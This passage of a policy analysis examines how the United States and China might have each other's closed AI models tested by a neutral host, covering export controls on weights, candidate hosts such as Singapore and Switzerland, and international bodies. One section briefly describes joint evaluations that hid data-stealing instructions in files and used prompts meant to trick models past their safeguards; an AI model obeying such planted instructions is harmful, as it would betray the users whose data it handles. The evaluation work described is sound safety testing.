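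Austria's neutrality could not keep intelligence officers off the institute's staff, though, or stop Washington from leaving. Austrian law has long punished secret intelligence work mainly when it harms Austria, so spying on a guest carried little legal risk. The institute avoided classified work, which limited what a spy could take. An AI test site would hold the kind of secrets IIASA avoided, and an accusation of spying, true or false, would give either power a reason to reject a result it did not like.

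### Whether the weights may leave home

A willing host is no use if the owner's government forbids the shipment. American and Chinese rules differ on what counts as an export.

| What crosses the border | American rules | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the developer has already published | Generally outside the rules | Outside the draft |
| Closed weights, sent to a host | An export; no list entry for weights in force, but the government can demand a licence by letter | An export if the model's technology is on the restricted list; forbidden if it is on the prohibited list |
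| A host's queries over a network | Disputed; the government treated them as an export in June 2026 | Not an export |

American regulations count any shipment or transmission out of the country as an export, which would include sending closed weights to Geneva. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving a foreigner access to weights is probably also a controlled "release" of technology. But most exports need a licence only if the item is on a control list or if the buyer or intended use is a concern. A Biden administration rule added the weights of advanced models to the list in January 2025. The Harvard Law Review article says the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, whereas Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the policy is not to enforce it. In either case, the list entry would not stop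 a shipment now.

The Commerce Department can still stop one by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. The letter Anthropic received on 12 June went much further, covering every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and counting an answer to a query as an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody.

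Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software was not an export. It adds that a bill before Congress would give the department the power it seemed to be claiming. An Anthropic customer sued. On 30 June the department withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The limits on Mythos 5 that MacCarthy and Schonander describe in July presumably rested on some other arrangement with the government.

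An American company could probably send its model weights to a Swiss laboratory today without a licence, but the Commerce Department could forbid this at any time. A sensible company would therefore ask the department first, and a host could not promise the Chinese side that a test would go ahead.

American export law would also apply inside the laboratory. Showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in Switzerland counts as re-exporting it to China, even if that person is on the laboratory's staff. If the weights needed a licence, the host might have to keep Chinese experts away from them, even though Beijing might believe the result because those experts were present. However, the regulations do not count sending unclassified software or technology under strong end-to-end encryption as an export, provided nobody deliberately stores it in China, Russia or another country under an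 American arms embargo. Encrypted weights could perhaps be stored in Switzerland on that basis, and the legal question would arise when somebody handed over the key.

The host's own computers come under a newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Testing one Chinese model takes far less computing than training it, so a small test site might stay below the threshold, but a host would want written confirmation. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since the Treasury Secretary also leads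 the American side of the AI dialogue with China, the negotiators would be able to arrange an exemption for agreed tests.

China's draft, published on 16 October, would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on key national sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. According to Xinhua, the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities. These are among the abilities an American government would most want to test.

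A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, while letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. Some exports would get automatic licences, including joint research that uses foreign resources and installation on a Chinese company's own cloud overseas. The ministry's examples do not include a test in a neutral laboratory, though a lawyer might argue that such a test is joint research. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for certain joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, so a host that belongs to it might have an advantage.

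Until the final list of technologies takes effect, China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and to name the recipient, country and purpose. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing would therefore probably learn of a test abroad before the weights left China.

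Both sets of rules therefore matter mainly for closed models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, so more Chinese models may become closed. In practice, testing closed weights abroad would require the consent of the owner's government, which an agreement between the two powers could include.

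### Who counts as neutral

In law, neutrality is mainly a wartime status. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state may not supply arms to either side in a war or let either side's troops cross its territory. Switzerland and Austria have committed to staying neutral in all future wars. Neither the conventions nor these commitments require them to treat two rivals alike in peacetime, or give China or the United States any rights over how a Swiss laboratory conducts a test.

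Non-alignment is a policy of staying out of military alliances, and a government can change it. Finland stayed out throughout the Cold War and joined NATO in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some countries, such as Singapore, have good working relations with both powers. These relations may be more useful for a test than a legal status, but they can deteriorate within months.

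Rival powers decide for themselves whether a host is neutral. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022 and maintained that it was still neutral because it was sending no weapons. That August, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

The negotiators of the Korean armistice avoided this argument by letting each side choose its own neutrals. The agreement of July 1953 banned both sides from bringing in additional troops or weapons, although they could replace worn-out weapons one for one. It set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The American-led UN Command picked Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders picked Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. All four qualified as neutral because the armistice required only that their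 forces had not fought in Korea.

The commission had twenty inspection teams. Ten were stationed at named ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and ten mobile teams were available to investigate suspected violations elsewhere. Switzerland and Sweden supplied half of each team's officers, and Poland and Czechoslovakia supplied the other half, so the teams split evenly on contested questions. The Swiss and Swedes complained that their colleagues blocked real inspections in the North. American commanders said the North was bringing in new combat aircraft that no team ever saw. In the South, where inspections were more open, the government accused the Polish and Czechoslovak officers of spying, and crowds demonstrated against the commission in 1955.

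The UN Command suspended the inspections in the South in mid-1956, and the teams in both halves of the country withdrew to the demilitarised zone. A year later the Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea. Swiss and Swedish officers at Panmunjom still monitor what remains of the armistice. The commission gave both sides a way to sign the armistice in 1953 and has been a useful point of contact since, but it could not determine whether either side was complying.

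An AI test could repeat two mistakes in the design of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea, which had equal numbers of members nominated by each camp and limited its routine inspections to ten ports of entry. A panel with equal numbers of experts from each camp would probably split over any result that needed judgement, as most results do. The side that owns the models also chooses which one to bring to the site, so it can keep a more dangerous one at home.

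### The candidates

No government has publicly offered to host tests of one power's closed models on behalf of the other. Switzerland has come closest. *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research* (Fischer and Wenger, 2019) proposed a Swiss centre for the responsible development of AI, but for shared research rather than testing. Swissinfo reports that the country wants to use its neutrality and diplomatic skill to mediate between East and West on AI. Geneva hosted the US–China talks of May 2024, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced plans for a summit there.

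Hosting a meeting carries very little risk, since the delegates take their secrets home. Switzerland has the laws, power supply and experience to host something more sensitive, and the Russian security company Kaspersky chose Zurich when it wanted to reassure Western customers about their data. But Crypto AG, the UBS affair and Switzerland's dependence on American chips count against it. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reported that the Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025 threatened to restrict even Switzerland's supply. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

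Norway has a long record as a mediator, and its government takes AI risk seriously. In September its prime minister joined Finland's president in calling for human control of advanced AI, and Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that frontier AI safety will be Norway's main priority when it leads Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. But Norway helped found NATO and is plainly on one side. On 12 November its digital minister and his British counterpart signed the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

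The statement describes the two countries as allies with shared democratic values. It sets out plans for their defence AI units to look for systems to develop and test together, and for Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, to share testing methods and knowledge of what advanced AI systems can do. None of this is legally binding, and a headquarters agreement could keep a test site separate from AI Norway. Still, if a Chinese company sent a closed model to Oslo, what Norwegian testers learned might reach London, and Britain shares intelligence very closely with the United States. China has also put pressure on Norway, freezing political relations for six years after the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo.

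Finland hosted the 1975 conference that produced the Helsinki Accords between East and West, and it would have been a natural host for AI testing between rival powers then. It has since given American forces access to fifteen military sites, which weakens its claim to neutrality.

A NATO member might still be a suitable host when China tests an American model. The leading closed models are American, so Washington has more to lose from a leak and would probably insist on a host it trusts. China would then have to decide whether a result from Norway or Finland was more useful than no result, and whether it could risk sending its test questions there.

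The United Arab Emirates has tried hard to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, joined China in the BRICS group in 2024, and lets American forces use its Al Dhafra air base. It also has money, electricity and very large data centres under construction. But Washington made the Emirates choose between American and Chinese AI equipment. The Emirati company G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese hardware from its systems when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The November 2026 rule again requires licences for advanced chip exports to a group of countries that includes the Emirates, and an Emirati data centre would also need permission to do much work for Chinese companies.

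The Emirates' own intelligence service would worry both powers. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped an Emirati unit hack the phones of activists and foreign officials. The Emirati government also wants to build leading AI models of its own, so it would have an obvious motive to steal the weights of models it hosted for testing.

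## Singapore's position between the United States and China

Singapore already does some of the work of an intermediary. Its government institute tests AI models jointly with other countries' institutes, and it hosts conferences where American and Chinese researchers write documents together. *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) described Singapore as a neutral hub for AI safety. But much of its reputation rests on meetings and documents.

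### What the researchers agreed

In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. On 26 April, Singapore's government gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries to list the research that AI safety most needed. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the resulting document, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had given the false impression that people disagree about safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

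The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US had already blacklisted. All took part as individuals, so the document did not commit any employer or government.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) called for "double-blindness" in testing. Testers should be unable to get at the model's weights, and the developer should be unable to find out exactly which tests they run. An intermediary between rivals has to solve this same problem, and American and Chinese researchers both put their names to this description of it. The paper describes secure methods as possible but leaves open how much access each kind of test needs and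 who would do the engineering. It also suggests that a country might want to warn others if it found that a new system posed a global risk of criminal misuse, but notes that methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

Singapore held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries. The list of contributors included Chinese companies for the first time (Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei), along with two people from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Concordia AI supplied one of the three lead writers and shared the secretariat with an American non-profit and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singaporean regulator responsible for most of the country's AI testing work.

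The conference's list also includes people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from a US federal agency. Elham Tabassi, who led work on the US government's main guide to AI risk, is listed under her new employer, the Brookings Institution. The conference therefore connected Chinese officials with American companies and academics, but not with the American officials who would have to approve a test.

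The second document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), adds little on double-blind testing. It reports firmer agreement among academics that deeper access improves scrutiny, and a gap between the secure equipment that is possible and what is in use. It is, in its own words, "not a policy document". Negotiators could borrow its language for a testing agreement, but they would still need someone with the authority to hand over a model.

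### Joint tests without China

Singapore's AI Safety Institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies. The other members represent Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). China is not a member. Singapore co-leads the network's work on testing, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

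The network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open Llama 3.1 model. The American institute did not take part in the next two exercises but has stayed in the network. NIST reported that CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 to compare methods of automated testing, and that it would keep advocating for US interests in the network. The members have since agreed on a guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which Singapore's institute hosts on its website.

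*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether chatbots' safeguards hold in languages other than English. The organisers took about 700 English prompts from public datasets, covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The partner institutes translated the prompts or checked machine translations. Singapore then ran them using Moonshot, an open-source testing tool, and a third model graded the answers. People from the institutes also graded the answers, and their grades overrode the model's where the two differed.

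The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on cyberattacks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the tools were simulated so that a misbehaving agent could do no real harm. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to find a fake passport, or ignored an instruction, which the testers had hidden in a file, to steal data.

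| | Chatbots (second exercise) | Agents (third exercise, Singapore's part) |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open | One closed and one open, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10, including Mandarin | 9, including Mandarin |
| Material | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Main result | Safeguards usually a little weaker outside English, but within about 10–15% of the English results | Average pass rate of about 46% for the closed model and 23% for the open one |
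| AI judges | Useful, but people still had to check subtle cases | Disagreed with human graders on 15–41% of tasks, depending on judge and language |
| Chinese or American institute taking part | Neither | Neither |

These exercises are good evidence that Singapore can organise a complicated test across many governments, but much weaker evidence that it can keep secrets, because they involved little that was secret. The prompts came mostly from public datasets, and the organisers put those for the second exercise online for anyone to use. Anyone could download the two models in that exercise, and the testers presumably accessed the closed model in the third as ordinary customers do.

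In the second and third exercises, the organisers also did not reveal which model got which score. They named the models in the second but not in the third. Keeping the scores anonymous makes sense when the aim is to improve testing methods, and it probably makes developers more comfortable, but a government that wants to know whether a particular rival model is dangerous needs that model's score.

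Even friendly testers had trouble agreeing on what counted as safe. The graders in the third exercise had to decide whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always harmful. The testers settled some of these cases by discussion and recommended agreeing on the criteria earlier next time. American and Chinese graders would have more reason to argue, because the result could embarrass one of their governments. Using an AI judge would not avoid the argument, because the AI judges often disagreed with the human graders. They were usually more lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

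Singapore has also tested a named closed American model, Anthropic's Claude. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 350 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries look for cultural stereotypes in the answers of Claude and three other models, none of them Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that rivals start with less sensitive subjects of this kind.

### A common way to run tests

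In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. It would set common methods for benchmarking and red-teaming, so that one organisation could repeat another's test and compare the results. *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (Tao, 2026) reported that the standard was not yet confirmed and that more than 35 national bodies would discuss it at a meeting in Singapore that week. The US and Chinese standards bodies both belong to the committee, so their experts can debate testing procedures there without having to defend a particular model.

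It would help an intermediary if both sides agreed in advance how many times to run each question and how to report failures, because the side that did worse would have fewer grounds for rejecting the result. But under such a standard, testers must still choose the dangerous questions, and it cannot oblige a company to supply a model. Repeating a test is also hard if the questions are secret, as they would have to be for nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. International standards commonly take about three years to write, and by then the models will have changed a great deal.

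Singapore is also starting to accredit private companies that test AI. Teo (2026) explained in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that businesses want to know which testers they can trust. Accreditation might reassure a Singapore bank buying a chatbot, but the Chinese and American governments would have their own views on who is fit to examine a model that worries them.

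### Why matching rulebooks is not testing

AI Verify is IMDA's framework for checking AI systems. It covers eleven principles, such as fairness, robustness and explainability, and combines software tests with questions about how a company manages its system. The American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing AI risks.

IMDA and NIST have matched the items in one document to those in the other. According to ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance*, the purpose is to lower the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. MDDI's *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a fact sheet the two governments agreed on, adds that their safety institutes planned to work together on the science of AI safety. TechNode Global reports a later mapping of NIST's guidance on generative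 AI.

Yew (2026), in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, reported in November that Singapore's IMDA and China's CAICT had also finished mapping their AI governance frameworks to each other. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, welcomed the work when they met in Beijing that month. Singapore therefore has official comparisons of its framework with the US and Chinese frameworks, which are useful to a company that sells in all three countries.

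Suppose such a company makes a medical chatbot. It runs AI Verify's robustness tests, keeps the records, and looks up which American or Chinese items those records also cover. No one in Washington or Beijing examines the chatbot or the large model underneath it. The company could match every item even if that model, with its safeguards removed, would help someone attack a power grid.

Terms that match in translation can also differ in meaning. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's rules for generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values". A model might fail a Chinese safety assessment because of its answer to a political question that an American tester would never ask. For the same reason, combining the two mappings does not produce an American–Chinese one. If each mapping pairs items that are only roughly alike, an American item and a Chinese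 item that both match the same Singaporean one may have little in common.

The mappings could still save time in drafting a test agreement, because officials would already know where the terms differ. They also show that a Chinese government institute will complete joint technical work with Singapore. The next step would be for the same two bodies to test a model together.

### What Singapore can get access to

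At the May conference, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, complained that governments depend on AI systems from a few companies and countries and may have limited insight into how they work. Since then, Singapore has signed memorandums of understanding with two American companies. Such memorandums set out intentions and are usually not binding.

IMDA signed the first of these agreements, with Microsoft, on 12 June 2026. The two will develop ways to test models, including in different languages, and share good practice. According to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026), Singapore hopes the agreement will help it find ways to access leading models for testing. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer in the way Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but pointed out that the company sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's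 models through its cloud service. Cloud customers can normally only query a model with its safeguards on.

On the same date, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the US export order, which would have stopped any work a Singaporean tester was doing with them. A memorandum with an American company gives testers only the access that the US government allows.

Anthropic signed its own memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry on 14 October, when it opened an office in the city. It promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models for safety and security. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) quotes the company's co-founder Ben Mann on the importance of working with safety institutes in Singapore and elsewhere. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased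 models. Like organisations elsewhere, those in Singapore can apply to a verification programme for cybersecurity work.

Singapore therefore has much less access than CAISI. If Singapore's institute tested Claude for China today, it would learn little more than a Chinese researcher could with a foreign account and a credit card. A serious test would need a separate agreement.

Chinese companies have also worked with Singapore, but with less access to models. Tencent and Ant International supplied case studies for Singapore's guidance on AI agents, alongside Google and Workday, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners*. In late 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's open Qwen model. Singapore can test open Chinese models like Qwen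 without permission, but it would need an agreement, and perhaps a Chinese export licence, to test closed ones.

### Open to both

Wong explained Singapore's policy on 21 November 2026, at the end of a four-day visit to China. He wants Singapore to be a place where companies can test and deploy American, Chinese and other technology, and gave self-driving cars as an example. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a commercial service there in 2028.

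During the visit the two governments also discussed cooperating on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, and on the international coordination of AI safety. Their officials have held a regular dialogue on digital policy since June 2024 (Werner, 2024, *Singapore and China Enhance Cooperation on Data Flows and AI Governance*). At a forum on China in September, Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How said countries needed enough common ground on evaluation and incident reporting "so that competition does not become recklessness". He compared Singapore's hopes for AI with its success as a financial centre, where firms from many countries do business with confidence (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

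Wong acknowledged that technology might have to split in sensitive, high-end areas. A leading AI model with its safeguards removed is among the most sensitive technologies. Protecting both governments' secrets would be a much bigger undertaking for Singapore than letting a Chinese taxi company and an American one drive on the same roads.

### Ties to Washington

GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Koh reports that Anthropic's stock market listing could value it at up to $2 trillion. If GIC held a hypothetical 1% stake at that valuation, and a Singaporean verdict that Claude was dangerous lowered the share price by 10%, GIC would lose $2 billion. GIC has also invested in Chinese technology, including Ant Group in 2018, so a verdict on a Chinese model could also cost Singapore money.

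Singapore also depends on American chips. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The reason was a "higher-than-normal" risk that the chips would end up in China (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). American officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

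Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Wong then offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use the chips. He added that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, but would make sure businesses complied with them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*). Beijing would probably see little difference between enforcing the controls and making sure businesses comply with them.

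On 1 December the US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg praised this cooperation and invited Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". He said the US government needed to know who could use a chip from the other side of the world, as well as where the chip was. He was plainly referring to Chinese users. In December 2025 Singapore also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chain for AI, which does not include China.

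These arrangements could interfere with a test. If American officials are allowed to check how a data centre uses its chips, they might ask to enter the one that holds Chinese test questions or a closed Chinese model. A headquarters agreement could keep them out, but Washington might then refuse to approve the chips. AsiaOne notes that the new licence requirement does not apply to American companies that run data centres in Singapore. Renting from one of them would make equipment easy to get but would expose the site to American court orders under the CLOUD Act.

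Singapore's security services are a further worry for China. Australian newspapers reported in 2013 that Singaporean intelligence had helped Australia and its allies tap undersea cables. The United States also has some reason for caution. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean academic, pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence. In July 2025 Singapore said that the hacking group UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure. The security company Mandiant links the group to China, but Singapore did not blame the Chinese government.

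### Do these ties disqualify it?

The argument against Singapore is that it has a financial interest in one of the companies it would test, needs chips whose export Washington controls, and has told American officials that it will help them check who uses those chips. China could reasonably fear that Singapore would play down a bad result for an American model or let test questions reach the United States, and Singapore might be unable to prove that it had done neither, even if it behaved properly.

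Defenders of Singapore as a host can reply that a country with no ties to either side would be useless, because neither government would know its officials or have much leverage to hold it to its word. Singapore has a great deal to lose by cheating either power, since it depends on trade and finance with both. Some political scientists have also argued that a biased mediator can be more effective than an unbiased one. As with Norway or Finland, Washington would be more willing to let a closed model go to a host it trusts.

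The reply works better for some jobs than for others. If China wants an American model tested, Singapore's closeness to Washington makes it more likely that the Americans will send the model. The main risks to China are that its test questions leak and that the verdict is false. China could limit both by bringing its own experts to watch, keeping its most sensitive questions at home and insisting that somebody other than Singapore grade the answers. GIC's stake matters much less if Singapore only provides and guards the building.

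Testing a closed Chinese model on behalf of the United States would be harder. China would be sending the weights to Singapore, which has promised to facilitate American checks on its data centres, and having good graders would not protect the weights. Beijing would probably want a host with fewer obligations to Washington, or would refuse to send the model. Singapore may therefore be a plausible host only for tests of American models on behalf of China, and China is unlikely to accept a scheme in which the host is always closer to the United States.

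Singapore's institute could find out more at little expense by inviting CAISI and CAICT to write questions on a subject that gives away no secrets, running them on one open American model and one open Chinese model, and publishing the scores by name. It already has the software and has done most of this with other partners. The models' weights would already be public, so a leak would do no harm. The two governments would then have to decide whether to accept a Singaporean result they did not like.

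## International bodies as testers

Singapore itself has proposed giving some of this work to an international body. In September and October 2026, its ministers suggested a UN treaty on AI and a global watchdog, and its prime minister signed a Finnish–Norwegian call for a new institution. A body that answered to many governments, including both rivals, would avoid Singapore's problem of being closer to one of them. Its founding treaty could also oblige members to admit inspectors, which no host state can do.

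### What leaders have proposed

The Finnish–Norwegian statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) came out on 21 September. It asks companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region can get evaluations it trusts. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

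Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call at its launch, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya and South Africa. Four of the possible hosts for a test site (Norway, Finland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were represented, but Switzerland was not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. A test between rivals would need the consent of the first two.

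The wording is also vague. An institution that "enables" verification might test models itself, or it might only write the procedures that states use to check on one another. The signers do not say who would hold the weights, who would write the secret questions, or what would happen if a company refused access.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that countries should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves most of the hard obligations for later. Members of the 1992 climate convention, for example, agreed on binding emission cuts only in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect in 2005 and which the United States never ratified. An AI convention could give a testing body a legal basis, but on that timetable several generations of models would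 be released before its inspectors could start work.

Balakrishnan also said that AI might need an institution like the International Telecommunication Union or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The function he had in mind was "setting common technical standards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He did not ask for inspections, which the IAEA is much better known for.

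*PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that on 12 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he wanted an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and progressively tighten its requirements. This is the only proposal from that autumn in which the international body itself would clearly examine models. But AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026) gives a more cautious account of the same event, in which Wong thought a binding global framework might be realistic only over time. For now, he recommended independent governing boards and mandatory audits for the developers of leading models. A national regulator could run such audits without an international body.

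In June, Wong described US–China agreement on AI governance as "a tall order" in the near term, according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026). At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, he proposed a smaller step, a trial system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on the way airlines and regulators learn from near misses. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) adds that he wanted small groups of interested countries to lead work on practical tools. Such a group could start without waiting for Washington or Beijing, but it could not access their closed models.

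Nine governments and nine companies went a little further in Paris on 9 November. The governments included Britain, France and Japan, which had been missing from the Finnish–Norwegian call in September, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), they say they will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The developers also promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could keep this promise without changing what it already does.

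Still, the Paris signatures matter because two of the companies whose closed models a rival would most want tested signed. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or any Chinese developer. Washington could therefore still override the companies' promises with another export order like the one of June 2026.

### Washington's opposition

Ten days after the Paris meeting, President Trump told the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He added that the United States would not allow anything that stifled "SI", his term for AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, gives the word as "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because a president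 who objects only to globalist rules might still accept a deal between two countries, while one who objects to robust rules might accept very little regulation of any kind. Both articles also report him saying that the technology had bad elements and needed careful management.

Xi Jinping called at the same meeting for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. China has often supported a larger role for the UN in AI, but it has not offered to open its unpublished models to a UN inspector, so Xi's support has so far required no concessions.

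Without the United States, a testing body would have only published models and ordinary customer access, which any government with a good laboratory already has. It would add something only if it had closed models to test, and most of those are in the United States, whose president says he will not allow global regulation.

### The bodies that already exist

Three international bodies already work on AI safety or governance and could in theory take on testing.

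| | Network of AI safety institutes (NAAIMES) | UN scientific panel | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Testing bodies of nine countries and the EU | 40 experts in a personal capacity | States that join China's initiative |
| The United States | Member | Voted against appointing the panel | Has stayed out |
| China | Not a member | Chinese scientists are on the panel | Founder |
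| Main work | Joint exercises and shared testing methods | Reviewing research | Development and common rules |
| Right to examine a closed model | None | None | None known |

The network has the most skill. Its members have run joint tests, and the governments and companies that met in Paris want it to help make results comparable between countries. But the network cannot demand access to a model. Its members get access only through their own agreements with companies, and some get far more than others.

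Britain's AI Security Institute has the best access of any member outside the United States. An opinion article by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes it as the only non-American body to get Anthropic's Mythos for a safety assessment. The institute published its findings within a week. It has tested more than 30 leading models, and before OpenAI released GPT-5 it found over a dozen weaknesses that could have helped a user develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all, but the institute cannot compel anyone to act. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributes its close partnership with the US government to Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. He can imagine Britain warning China about a model that could help build a biological weapon. China would presumably be interested in such a warning but doubt that it was complete.

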